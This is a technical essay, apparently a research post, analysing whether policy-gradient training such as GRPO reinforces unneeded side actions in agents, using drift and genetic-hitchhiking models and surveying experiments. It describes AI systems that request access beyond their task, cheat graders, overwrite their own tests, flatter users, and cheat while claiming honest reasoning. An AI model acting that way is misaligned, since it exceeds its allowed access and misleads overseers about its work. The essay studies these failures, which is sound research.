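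With more than two actions available, an action with zero advantage may still gain or lose some probability as the probabilities of the others change. For example, it might gain probability as a common bad action becomes less likely. If a better action exists, the gain is temporary, because $v(s)$ rises as the agent learns to take the better action, and the advantage of the action that gained then becomes negative.

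Two sets of experiments on language models fit the formula. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, apply the two-way comparison to correct and incorrect reasoning in mathematics. If correct reasoning leads to the right answer at rate $\alpha_c$ and incorrect reasoning at rate $\beta_c$, and the model reasons correctly with probability $p$, the average GRPO advantages in large groups are

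$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha_c-\beta_c)}{\sigma}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{-p(\alpha_c-\beta_c)}{\sigma}$$

for correct and incorrect reasoning respectively. Both are zero if the two rates are equal. In their training runs the grader checked only the final answer, yet correct reasoning became more common from the early stages, and the improvement carried over to new questions. Another language model judged whether the reasoning was correct, so the size of the effect depends on that judge.

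Pang and Wang trained a 7-billion-parameter model to find inputs that make a given function produce a given output. The model could work backwards from the output or guess whole inputs one at a time, and again the grader checked only the answers. Cutting the maximum response from 8,000 to 5,000 tokens led the trained model to work backwards more often on harder, unfamiliar tasks, as expected if a tighter limit makes wasted guesses more harmful. However, accuracy did not improve on every set of tasks. Neither group tested an action that makes no difference at all, so their results support the formula only where success rates differ. Only the proof supports the claim that the average effect is exactly zero when success rates are equal.

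### Where the conditions fail

The proof requires that the current policy generated the runs. In practice, algorithms often reuse one batch of runs for several updates, though the first update changes the policy. Suppose the agent started the server 20% of the time when the batch was collected, and that probability has since fallen to 10%. The gradient is now 0.9 for runs that started the server and −0.1 for runs that didn't. In a situation with a 0.90 chance of success and a baseline of 0.25, the old data give an average push of $(0.2\times0.9-0.8\times0.1)\times0.65=+0.065$, back toward 20%.

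The standard remedy, which Liu describes, is to multiply each action's term by its new probability divided by its old one. Here the ratios are 0.5 for starting the server and 1.125 for leaving it alone, and they bring the average push back to zero. Liu cautions that this corrects for the change in how likely the agent is to choose each action, but not for the change in which situations it meets. That limitation matters little for an idle action, because the average push is zero in each situation, however often the situation occurs.

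The update must also be unbiased, at least in the sense that the weight on a run does not depend on the idle action. Some known distortions in GRPO meet this requirement. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) notes that the only success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.87, while each success in an evenly split group gets 1. According to *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026), groups of eight or fewer tend to underestimate advantages on hard tasks and overestimate them on easy ones. These distortions change how much the model learns from each task, but they depend only on the rewards, so they create no average push on an idle action. Clipping and some adjustments for length can move an idle action whatever the reward, because they depend on the action's own probability or on the number of tokens it adds. Pang and Wang's proof leaves out clipping and the usual penalty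 for straying from a reference model.

The average effect is zero, but training uses a finite number of runs. In the example with a 25% success rate, each run changes the server's log-odds by +0.6, −0.2, −0.15 or +0.05. With enough runs and a small learning rate, these changes nearly cancel, but a batch that happens to contain several lucky runs with the server will make the server more likely. The baseline matters when runs are finite, even though it drops out of the average. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) analyses a related method that, without a baseline, can settle permanently on an inferior action after an unlucky series of samples. Subtracting the expected reward makes the updates less aggressive and prevents this.

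The remaining condition is that training on other actions does not change the probability of the idle one. This never holds exactly in a language model, because its actions share parameters. The idle action causes no change to those parameters on average, but useful calls in the same run do. For example, if the agent learns that starting a test server helps, the update may also make it more likely to start a spare one.

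## Chance effects in finite training

An action with no average effect on reward can still become more or less likely by chance, because training uses a finite sample. This is called *chance drift*. Once a few lucky runs have made the spare server more common, the reward will not reverse the change, because the server does not affect the outcome. Psychologists debated a similar effect in animals decades before anyone trained a language model.

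### Pigeons and a food timer

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), the psychologist B. F. Skinner described eight hungry birds that a timer fed at regular intervals, typically 15 seconds apart, whatever they were doing. Six developed a clear habit. One turned counter-clockwise around the cage, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums. Skinner proposed that each bird tended to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when the food arrived. This made it more likely to be doing the same thing at the next delivery, which strengthened the habit further.

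One bird developed a habit of hopping from side to side. When Skinner switched the timer off, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped, and when he restarted the timer, the hopping returned. After he extinguished the habit again and restarted the timer, the bird began walking around the cage instead and never went back to hopping.

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, kept closer records. They gave four pigeons free food, either every 12 seconds or at varying intervals that averaged 8 seconds, while an observer logged what each bird did and when. All four birds ended up pecking at the wall around the food opening shortly before the food came. In the first few sessions, three of the four had mostly kept their heads in the opening, and this was what they were most often doing when food arrived. They then abruptly dropped this habit and started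 to peck, although on Skinner's account the food should have entrenched it. One of the three had not pecked in any earlier session. Because food makes pigeons peck, Staddon and Simmelhag thought the expectation of food explained most, but not all, of the final habits.

Skinner stood by his observation in a later book, *Upon Further Reflection*, and reported that he had repeated it many times. Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022) side with his critics in their review, *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*. In many of the studies they cover, pigeons that had learned to peck a key for food pecked much less, and sometimes almost stopped, once the food came whether or not they pecked. People do not reliably form such habits either. For *Superstitious behavior in humans*, Ono (1987) put 20 students in a booth with three levers and gave them points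 on a timer. Most developed no consistent behavior, but three developed lasting superstitions. One of the three made a few short pulls on a lever followed by long ones, and another touched many of the things in the booth.

The animal evidence therefore gives little reason to expect accidental habits to be common. It also doesn't show what a policy gradient does, because the learning rules differ. The reward in Skinner's experiment was always the same, so a policy gradient with the expected reward as its baseline would have $R-b=0$ at every delivery and learn nothing. Skinner's explanation describes something closer to a learner without a baseline, which strengthens whatever it has just done.

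### A random walk without a direction

The size of chance drift follows from the four kinds of run in the server example. The agent starts the server with probability $p=0.2$ and succeeds in 25% of runs either way. Let $x$ be 1 if it starts the server and 0 if it doesn't. One run changes the log-odds by $\alpha(R-b)(x-p)$. Since the reward and the choice are independent, and both brackets average zero, the variance of this change is the product of the two variances:

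$$\alpha^2\,p(1-p)\,\mathrm{Var}(R)=\alpha^2\times0.16\times0.1875=0.03\,\alpha^2$$

The typical change from one run is the square root of this, about $0.17\alpha$. Changes from separate runs add up like the steps of a random walk, so after $N$ runs the typical distance from the starting point is about $\alpha\sqrt{0.03N}$. With the illustrative learning rate of 0.01, 10,000 runs give a standard deviation of 0.17 in the log-odds. If developers trained many copies of the agent this way, about two thirds would end up starting the server between 17% and 23% of the time.

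A single run raises the log-odds 65% of the time, usually by the small amount that comes from failing without the server. Decreases are less frequent but larger on average, and over thousands of runs the total change is about as likely to be negative as positive.

The typical drift due to chance grows with the square root of the number of runs, $N$, while a consistent push grows in proportion to $N$. If the server lowers the success rate by five percentage points, the average push against it overtakes the typical drift after about 470 runs. If it lowers the rate by half a point, this takes about 47,000 runs. The learning rate cancels out of this comparison. Chance can therefore dominate for a large part of training when an action lowers the success rate only very slightly.

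Larger batches reduce drift. If developers average each update over 64 runs instead of 16 and keep the learning rate and number of updates the same, the standard deviation of the drift halves. If they also quadruple the learning rate to finish in a quarter of the updates, the benefit disappears.

The factor $p(1-p)$ limits how much chance can change the frequency of rare actions. Suppose the agent requests write access to an unrelated repository in one run out of 1,000. After 10,000 runs, the typical copy makes the request in 0.099% to 0.101% of its runs. Each success that includes the request raises the request's log-odds by about 0.0075, so making it ten times as common would take the equivalent of roughly 300 such successes with no offsetting failures. A real model may change more per run than these figures assume, but an action that the agent rarely takes still has few opportunities to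 be reinforced by chance.

### Ten times as many opportunities

A long run may offer many chances to start a spare server. If the same parameters govern all $n$ chances, each run contributes $n$ random terms to the update instead of one, and the variance grows $n$-fold, to $0.03\,n\,\alpha^2$. With ten chances per run, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ times as large. Starting again from 20%, two thirds of the copies would then lie between about 13% and 30% after 10,000 runs.

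This is close to the largest growth one should expect. An agent that tends to repeat its first choice makes its later choices with near certainty, and near-certain choices produce small gradients. If each opportunity is governed by different parameters, those parameters drift separately and no faster than before. A language model falls between these two cases because it partly shares what it learns across similar situations.

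Dividing the update by the length of the run, as the original GRPO formula does, reverses the growth. A run of 2,000 calls with ten opportunities contributes ten times the variance of a run of 200 calls with one, but dividing by a length ten times as great cuts the variance by a factor of 100. What remains is a tenth of the original variance. The division also shrinks what the agent learns from any single call that decided the outcome. Relative to a run of 200 calls, the sizes per run are:

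| | Signal from one decisive call | Typical drift of the idle action | Signal divided by drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 calls, one opportunity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2,000 calls, ten opportunities, changes added up | 1 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 2,000 calls, ten opportunities, divided by length | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

With or without the division, the decisive call stands out less from the noise in longer runs, and restoring the original signal-to-noise ratio takes ten times as many runs. This inefficiency, which Karpathy complained about, means that long tasks take more runs to learn from, but it does not make idle actions more likely on average.

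### Genetic drift in GRPO

Biologists have long studied the same kind of random walk, which they call genetic drift. In a finite population, a gene variant that neither helps nor harms its carriers still becomes more or less common by luck, because only some individuals pass on their genes. The effect is weaker in larger populations. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) liken GRPO's average update to natural selection and the noise from a finite group to genetic drift.

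For a group of $G$ runs in which the policy chooses among several options with probabilities $\mathbf{p}$, they give the covariance of the sampling noise as

$$\frac{1}{G}\left(\mathrm{Diag}(\mathbf{p})-\mathbf{p}\mathbf{p}^{\top}\right)$$

For a choice between two options, this reduces to a variance of $p(1-p)/G$. If the agent starts its server 20% of the time, the observed share in a group of eight runs has a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, so often either none or three of the runs start a server. The standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size and approaches 0 as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

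Rad and colleagues also came close to testing the zero average directly. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on about 10,000 Python problems and corrupted the grader. In one setting, the grader passed half of the correct programs and half of the incorrect ones. Nothing the model wrote could then affect its chance of reward, so every choice it made was incidental, including the choices that made a program correct. After 1,410 updates, the share of held-out problems that the model solved at the first attempt had risen by 0.6 percentage points to 13.4%, averaged over five training runs. That is three or four more problems out of 594. With an accurate grader, the share rose by 8.0 points.

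In another setting, the grader passed 60% of incorrect programs and 50% of correct ones. With this small but consistent bias, accuracy fell to 0.16% in the same number of updates that had barely changed it when rewards were random. Rad and colleagues caution that zero rewards for overlong responses may have added to the drop. The result suggests that the average update behaves roughly as the theory predicts in a real model, even over many steps, although the experiment measured accuracy and did not track idle habits such as redundant commands.

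These runs left out the usual penalty for straying from a reference model. Rad and colleagues show mathematically that the penalty pulls the random walk back toward the reference model's rate, which is the only stable point when the reward carries no information. With the penalty, an idle action's frequency would fluctuate around its original value instead of drifting further and further from it.

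### A small upward term for rare actions

Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022), in *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, derived a fuller equation for a single choice between two actions. If $x$ is the probability of one of them, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the average rewards of that action and the other, they find that $x$ changes on average by

$$u(x)=\alpha\,x(1-x)(r_1-r_2)+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}(1-2x)\,m$$

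The first term, called selection, is zero when the action makes no difference. The second is called mutation, by analogy with a standard equation of population genetics. The quantity $m$ is positive and grows with the spread of the rewards around the baseline, so the mutation term is positive whenever $x$ is below one half. This makes rare actions more likely, even those that make no difference.

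The average probability of a rare action can rise even though, as proved earlier, the average change in its log-odds is zero. This is because a rise in the log-odds of a rare action adds more percentage points than an equal fall removes. Starting from 1%, a rise of 1 in the log-odds takes a lucky copy to 2.7%, and a fall of 1 takes an unlucky copy to 0.4%. If rises and falls are equally likely, the average goes up to about 1.5%.

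The size of the term depends heavily on the method. Fabbricatore and Palyulin's equation is for the *natural* policy gradient, a variant that rescales each update and takes much larger steps in the log-odds of rare actions. For the plain gradient, the same expansion multiplies the second term by $x^2(1-x)^2$. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a reward variance of 0.1875, 10,000 runs of the natural version would raise an idle action from 1% to about 9% on average. The plain version would raise it to 1.0009%, which is far too small a change to support the hitchhiking argument. GRPO builds on the plain gradient, but the software that applies its updates usually rescales them too, so the true figure for a given model could be larger.

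### Competition among correct answers

In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) treat each complete answer as one option and consider the case where several answers are equally correct. They prove that REINFORCE and GRPO, with a small enough learning rate and no penalty for straying from a reference model, almost surely end up giving only one of the correct answers, even though all of them earn the same reward.

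Luck and the starting probabilities both affect which answer survives. When Rad and colleagues remove the sampling noise from their equations, the correct answer that was most common at the start wins, because each option's parameter moves in proportion to how often the policy samples it. Suppose 10% of an agent's runs succeed with a spare server and 40% succeed without one. The other half fail, and the server appears in the same proportion of those runs. Against a baseline of 0.5, the average push is $0.10\times0.5=0.05$ on succeeding with the server and $0.40\times0.5=0.20$ on succeeding without it. The server's share of successful runs therefore falls, and as failures become rare, its overall share drops below the original 20%.

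Sampling adds to this advantage. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) includes a proof that correct answers with a higher initial probability are more likely to be reinforced. A rare correct answer may never come up during training, in which case it cannot be reinforced.

This kind of competition works against the hitchhiking argument when the unneeded action is rare. Most successful runs don't request access to an unrelated repository, and these runs displace the ones that do. The same process would favour a wasteful action that already appears in most successes. The proof treats a whole answer as a single option and describes the limit of endless training. How much of the result carries over to agents depends on how closely a model's choices are linked. If an agent fixes the bug and then decides separately whether to start a server, the second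 choice doesn't affect its reward, so the share of runs that start a server will only drift by chance.

### When early luck persists

The baseline can determine how much an agent's early chance choices affect what it learns. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied a choice between two actions with fixed rewards of 1 and 0, using a baseline of −1. Subtracting the baseline gave the worse action a value of $0-(-1)=+1$, so each time the agent chose it, the agent became more likely to choose it again. They call this *committal* behaviour. In 100 training runs at each of three step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs got stuck on the worse action, and the share rose with step size.

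A high baseline has the opposite effect. Most actions then earn less than the baseline, so the agent becomes less likely to repeat them and keeps trying alternatives. Chung and colleagues separated this effect from the effect of noise by comparing two baselines that gave the updates the same variance, one above the variance-minimizing value and one below it. When the available actions had rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, every run with the higher baseline found the best action, while some runs with the lower baseline settled on the action worth 0.7.

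These failures occurred with the natural gradient. For the plain gradient, Chung and colleagues prove a convergence result for two actions. According to *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, an agent trained with the natural gradient also keeps trying every action if the expected reward is subtracted and the step size is suitable, because no action's probability then falls faster than in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of updates.

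An idle action has no better alternative for the agent to learn, so the effects of early luck persist even with a good baseline. A low baseline makes the steps larger. For the server with a 25% success rate, lowering the baseline from 0.25 to −1 raises the variance per run from $0.03\alpha^2$ to $0.28\alpha^2$. With these larger steps, some copies quickly come close to always or never starting the server. The factor $p(1-p)$ is small there, so the habit changes little from then on.

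GRPO's baseline is the average reward on the task, so it is about right at the start of a run but can be too low later. In the earlier example, the agent starts its server only after its own tests pass, when its chance of success is 90%, while the baseline is 0.42. Nine times out of ten, the update strengthens whichever choice the agent made about the server. The push on that choice still averages zero, but its variance is about 3.6 times what it would be with a baseline of 0.90. Idle actions near the end of promising runs should therefore drift faster than others. The hitchhiking argument also seems most plausible for these actions, since almost every transcript that contains one ends in success.

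### Drift and the horizon claim

Chance drift and hitchhiking would produce different results in the earlier test with 20-call and 200-call tasks. Suppose the short tasks offer one opportunity to take the unneeded permission and the long tasks offer ten, and all the copies start out taking it 20% of the time. If only drift is at work, the typical copy stays near 20% at both task lengths, and the average is no higher for the long-task copies. Rates vary more among the long-task copies than among the short-task copies if the algorithm adds up the changes from all calls, and less if it divides by length.

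Comparing one copy from each group would show very little. If the changes are summed, with a learning rate of 0.01 and 10,000 training runs, the standard deviation of the log-odds is 0.17 for the short-task copies and 0.55 for the long-task copies. A long-task copy could easily end up at 30% by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true average rise from 20% to 25%, developers would need about 31 copies at each horizon. Training that many copies is feasible with small models but hardly with the largest ones.

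The same problem affects evidence from models in use. If a company trains one large model and finds that it unexpectedly tends to request extra permissions, drift could explain the habit, provided that it was not very rare to begin with. Drift would also produce models that request fewer permissions, but these are less likely to prompt an incident report. Collecting only reports of overreach would therefore make drift look like a systematic tendency toward overreach.

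Chance drift therefore does not support the horizon claim as a statement about typical agents. Longer runs can make a single agent's outcome less predictable, but they do not make the typical agent more likely to overreach at each opportunity. If many independently trained agents moved toward the same unneeded action, the cause would have to be a consistent push in that direction, such as a correlation between the action and success.

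## When side actions go together with success

A correlation between an idle action and success can push the action in the same direction in every copy of an agent, unlike chance drift. This correlation, called *linkage*, arises when the idle action shares a cause with success or shares parameters with something useful. The push comes from training on other choices, so linkage is compatible with the proof that training has no average effect on a choice that makes no difference. This compatibility makes linkage the strongest form of the hitchhiking argument.

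### Hitchhiking genes

The biologists John Maynard Smith and John Haigh introduced the term "hitchhiking" in 1974. Suppose a useful mutation arises on one chromosome. Its carriers leave more offspring, which inherit a long stretch of that chromosome along with the mutation. A nearby gene variant therefore spreads too, even if it does nothing for its carriers or harms them slightly. This stops when recombination, in which paired chromosomes exchange pieces, puts the mutation on a chromosome without the variant. The mutation can then spread alone. Such exchanges are rarer the closer together the two lie.

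A tendency that raises an agent's chance of reward, such as persistence, is like a useful mutation. An action that doesn't affect reward but tends to occur in the same runs is like a neutral mutation near the useful one. Runs that contain one without the other weaken the link between them, as recombination does between mutations.

A policy gradient adjusts a network's parameters individually rather than in blocks, according to each parameter's own influence on the actions in the run. If a parameter affects only the idle action, its average update is zero, however useful the rest of the run was. Success therefore does not, on average, reinforce every action in the transcript. The idle action could still be reinforced if an early choice makes both it and the useful behaviour more likely, or if one parameter influences both.

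Linkage also lasts longer in agents than in genes. Recombination gradually erases the correlation between two genes, but an agent's policy makes the idle action likely whenever the useful tendency is present, so the correlation reappears in every run. Without a penalty on the idle action, it can last indefinitely.

In genetic hitchhiking, a spreading mutation carries along whatever variant happens to lie beside it and displaces the alternatives. An unneeded action can likewise become rarer in training if the tendencies that earn reward usually occur without it. This linkage increases overreach in general only if those tendencies occur with overreach more often than with restraint.

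### A persistent mode and a useless habit

In a hypothetical example, an agent starts 30% of its runs in "persistent mode" by writing a plan to keep trying until everything works. Each task has several stages, and the agent must pass all of them to earn the reward. It passes each stage with probability 0.95 in persistent mode and 0.85 otherwise. Once per run, it can request access to an unrelated repository. It does so in 40% of persistent runs and 5% of the others, or $0.3\times0.40+0.7\times0.05=15.5\%$ overall. The access never affects any stage.

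For a task with $n$ stages, the persistent share of successful runs is

$$m_n=\frac{0.3\times0.95^n}{0.3\times0.95^n+0.7\times0.85^n}$$

and the share of successful runs that contain the request is $0.05+0.35\,m_n$.

| Stages | Success rate, persistent | Success rate, otherwise | Persistent share of successes | Share of successes with the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 85% | 32% | 16.3% |
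| 5 | 77% | 44% | 43% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 60% | 20% | 57% | 24.8% |
| 20 | 36% | 3.9% | 80% | 32.9% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 0.03% | 99% | 39.7% |

On long tasks, the request would look useful in transcripts even though it does nothing. Persistent runs have a small advantage at each stage, which compounds, so they account for most successes on long tasks, and they often contain the request. On 20-stage tasks, runs with the request succeed 28.6% of the time, compared with 10.7% for runs without it. Rerunning the task from the moment of the request, with and without it, would show no difference in success rate.

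The proof still applies to the request itself. When the agent decides whether to make it, the plan is already part of the situation, so the average push on that decision is zero in either mode. Training favors the persistent plan because it raises the chance of success. As persistent runs grow from 30% of the total toward 100%, the share of runs with the request rises from 15.5% toward 40%. It stops there because the request rate within persistent mode doesn't change, apart from chance drift.

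The horizon's effect depends on the training method. If developers train the model to imitate its own successes, each round on $n$-stage tasks multiplies the odds of persistent mode by $(0.95/0.85)^n$. One round on 20-stage tasks multiplies them by 9.2, the same as four rounds on 5-stage tasks.

With the plain policy gradient, by contrast, the average push on the plan is proportional to the gap between the two success rates, which is 33 percentage points for 5 stages, 40 for 10, 32 for 20 and 8 for 50. So a run on a 20-stage task promotes persistence about as much as a run on a 5-stage task, and a run on a 50-stage task promotes it much less because almost every attempt fails. With large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the initial push about 1.4 times as strong on 20-stage tasks as on 5-stage tasks, but it is still weaker on 50-stage tasks than on either.

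The steep rise in the last column of the table therefore overstates the effect of longer tasks under a policy gradient. The ceiling is also 40% at every length. In this example, task length changes how fast the habit spreads, so agents trained on short and long tasks would differ most partway through training.

### What a small cost does

Now suppose the request wastes a little time and lowers the chance of success by a twentieth, from 35.8% to 34.1% in a persistent 20-stage run. Developers train in rounds, each time imitating the successes of the previous round. Over the first two rounds, the request rises from 15.5% to about 37% of runs, because persistence spreads much faster than the lower success rate can reduce the request, and then it declines. Each round multiplies the odds of the request within persistent mode by 0.95, so it takes 26 rounds to bring the rate back below 15.5% and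 50 rounds to bring it below 5%.

A harmful habit can thus spread early and disappear later, and if training ends after a few rounds, the agent keeps the habit near its peak. The decline also depends on having persistent runs without the request, which do better than persistent runs with it. If every persistent run contained the request, there would be nothing to compare them with, and the habit would last as long as the benefit of persistence exceeded the harm from the habit.

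### Shared parameters

Linkage through shared parameters has no such limit. Suppose a change in one parameter that adds 1 to the log-odds of persistence also adds $c$ to the log-odds of the request. Of the two, only persistence contributes to the average update of this parameter. Raising persistence from 30% to 90% of runs raises its log-odds by 3.04, so the log-odds of the request change by $3.04\,c$.

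With $c=0.25$, the share of runs that include the request rises from 15.5% to 28%. With $c=1$ it reaches 79%, and with $c=-0.25$ it falls to 8%. The proof's last condition fails here because training on one action changes the probability of another. A parameter that affects only the request could undo the change, but on average training doesn't push it to do so unless the request lowers the reward.

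Developers could tell the two kinds of linkage apart by measuring how often the agent makes the request in persistent runs, before and after training. A shared cause leaves this rate at 40%, while shared parameters would change it.

### Which patterns training selects

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) gives a more general account of which tendencies spread. It describes an AI's behaviour as the combined result of *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside the model that influence its actions in particular contexts. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the actions it produces cause training to strengthen it. In the paper's causal graph for a coding agent, actions lead to passed tests and a reward model score, which together produce the reward, and the reward determines which patterns still have influence after training.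 One can predict how much influence a pattern will have by working out which actions it would produce and following their effects through the graph.

They summarize one result as "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for", but this holds only if the pattern's own actions affect the reward. For example, suppose a pattern aims for a high reward number in the log files. If the agent gets this by editing the logs, the reward used in training doesn't change and the pattern gains no influence. If its best option is to pass the tests, the logged number and the training reward both go up, and the pattern gains influence. So on this model a tendency to seek unneeded access does not spread by itself, but it can spread as part of a broader pattern that earns reward.

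Mallen and Shlegeris also argue that widely applicable patterns receive more updates in total than narrow ones. Persistence helps in almost any long task, so training on many kinds of tasks can strengthen it. A side action that shares parameters with persistence could then become more common, even in tasks where it never appeared during training.

Often several patterns earn the same reward, so selection doesn't favour one over another. What the agent learns is then influenced by what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, such as habits from earlier training or a bias toward simpler patterns. In the example, persistence earns the same reward with or without the access request, which is why the initial 40% survives. Patterns that produce identical behaviour in training can still lead to different behaviour later. An agent that requests access out of habit would probably go on making idle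 requests, while one that wants resources for some long-term goal might use the access once it had a chance.

The model has limits, several of which are acknowledged in the original paper. It treats training as selection over one typical episode, although the order of events may matter. For example, if early penalties teach an agent to avoid one way of cheating, it may never try a subtler version that would have been rewarded. The model also barely covers AIs that reflect on their own motives and revise them.

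### Why agents keep going

*Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, an essay on why language models keep cheating, suggests how persistence could become a default. Many training tasks have no user for the agent to return to. An agent that stops and reports that it is stuck earns no reward, so continuing is better even with a 1% chance of success. The reward then favours persistence itself, so persistence is not an incidental action.

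Some developers reward an agent for admitting failure, for instance when the task refers to a repository that doesn't exist. But an agent usually discovers such problems early. If no training task lets the agent work for ten million tokens before discovering that the task is impossible, the agent may learn to give up early or not at all. The essay also suggests that companies simulate users inconsistently, so the agent finds no general rule for when to ask for clarification and presses ahead by default. The author calls these explanations speculative and has no direct evidence about the quality of simulated users.

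If the argument about late stopping is right, training on longer tasks would itself teach the agent to keep going for longer. Whether the agent would also overreach more depends on what it does once it has exhausted the ordinary methods. In OpenAI's test-currency case, persistence led to overreach, although the overreach was useful.

*Simulated Users & Sad AIs* extends the argument to an internal state. It cites Anthropic research in which something that functions like desperation became active in a model as its tests kept failing, and this state was linked to cheating. Developers prefer to train on tasks the model usually fails, so the state is probably active during many of the eventual successes. According to the essay, training on these successes may strengthen the desperation and, with it, the inclination to cheat, even when the grader catches every instance of cheating.

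This has the same gap as the first premise of the hitchhiking argument. Failed runs also affect training, and they probably involve more desperation, since failing tests cause it. Training reinforces desperation on average only if more desperate attempts at the same task succeed more often, perhaps because the agent tries for longer.

Side actions can correlate negatively with success, as they did in a sample from competitive programming. *X-Coder* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 700 attempts by a trained model at 175 problems. Sixty attempts (8.6%) contained a hard-coded sample answer or a degenerate guess, and 59 of them failed every hidden test. Only one of the 566 attempts that passed (0.18%) contained such a pattern, and it also included a correct general algorithm, so the hard-coded answers served no purpose.

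That one attempt fits the hitchhiking argument, because it succeeded and included a trick that didn't contribute to the success. Yet imitating the 566 successes would make such tricks rarer. It is unclear from the count whether hard-coding caused the failures or the model resorted to it on problems it couldn't solve. Either way, a behaviour that appears mainly when the agent is stuck will tend to be linked with failure. This may also apply to some kinds of overreach, such as searching other people's machines for a missing resource.

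### Cheating and other misbehaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic published the best-known experiment on linked traits in reinforcement learning. A model learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved in other ways that the training had not rewarded. When Anthropic stated in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the other misbehaviour did not appear.

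Others have since repeated the experiment with open models and tools. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* covers two versions. In one, the prompt tells the model about the loopholes, and in the other, the model has read about them in synthetic documents. Both produced some broader misbehaviour. The prompted version gave more extreme examples, but some runs with synthetic documents had higher rates overall. Some runs also used a penalty that led the model to cheat while claiming in its written reasoning to solve the problem properly. Runs without the penalty, in which the model reasoned openly about cheating, produced more of the broader misbehaviour.

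The effect does not always appear. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, June 2026) describes two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, trained on a varied set of coding tasks with exploitable graders. Both learned to cheat, cheated on new tasks with a different structure, and sought reward more than before. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. But neither model developed the extreme misbehaviour seen in earlier work. A comment under the post describes similar findings from OpenAI, whose model showed no sign of a villainous persona in its reasoning when it took misaligned actions. Cheating thus seems to spread readily to other opportunities to cheat, but to other kinds of harm only under some conditions.

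Cheating is a poor model of an inert side action because it raised the reward, so perfect credit assignment would have strengthened it too. In the genetic analogy, cheating is the useful mutation and the other misbehaviour is the neighbouring mutation that spreads with it. Even this comparison is loose, because researchers found the wider misbehaviour in evaluations after training, and it may not have occurred in any training run. A transcript's score can't directly reinforce an action that isn't in the transcript, so the likely explanation is shared parameters.

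The experiment therefore supports the claim that rewarding one behaviour can increase another that earned nothing, but it gives much less support to the claim that persistence increases unneeded access. Changing the prompt weakened the link because cheating then implied that the model was following the rules rather than breaking them. Persistence is an ordinary virtue in an assistant and doesn't imply rule-breaking. The experiments also didn't compare short and long tasks, so they don't test the horizon claim.

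### Separating traits with a prompt

*Inoculation prompting* means requesting an unwanted trait during training so that the model shows less of it later. In a toy example from *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on correct answers to school mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both traits on unrelated questions. They repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example, and removed the instruction afterwards. This model answered in English but still often used capitals. Inoculating against capitals instead produced a model that answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

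Every training example still contained both traits, unlike in genetic recombination, which separates traits by producing individuals with only one of them. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes one trait less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. This is plausible because the gradient for a two-way choice is $1-p$ when the model produces an option that has probability $p$. If the model would ordinarily answer in Spanish 1% of the time, the gradient is 0.99. If the instruction raises this to 99%, the gradient is 0.01, and the model has almost nothing left to learn about Spanish. The capitals remain as surprising as before, so the model still learns to use them.

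The same method worked on more serious traits. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code, examples of cheating, or even unpopular tastes in art can produce broad misbehaviour, known as *emergent misalignment*. Tan and colleagues found that one instruction during training, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced this misbehaviour in all three cases, and the model still learned the narrow behaviour. But inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it somewhat worse at learning to write in capitals, which didn't happen in a smaller model.

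These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates fixed examples. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* tests inoculation in reinforcement learning with a small model, Qwen3-4B. In one environment, the model could overwrite the tests that graded its code. In another, it earned part of its reward for flattering users in medical conversations. The paper compares inoculation with two ways of penalizing detected cheating. The best interventions matched the performance of models trained in an environment where cheating was impossible.

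Removing a prompt can also create a link. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test, and told it to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing the solution. The model cheated 28% of the time. They kept only the 146 honest solutions and fine-tuned the model on these without the instruction. The model then cheated more often than before on new problems of the same kind.

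The reasoning that came with the honest solutions may explain why. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. The model had apparently learned to think about passing tests, which led it to cheat when nothing filtered the results. This resembles a hitchhiking trait, since the training data contained no cheating.

The control condition limits what this result implies for ordinary outcome training. When Azarbal and colleagues kept the instruction in place during fine-tuning, the model cheated less than before. Cheating increased only when the training prompt differed from the one that had produced the solutions. In that case, the model was imitating reasoning it would seldom have produced under the training prompt, so the proof of zero average effect does not apply, because it requires runs generated by the current policy.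 The researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

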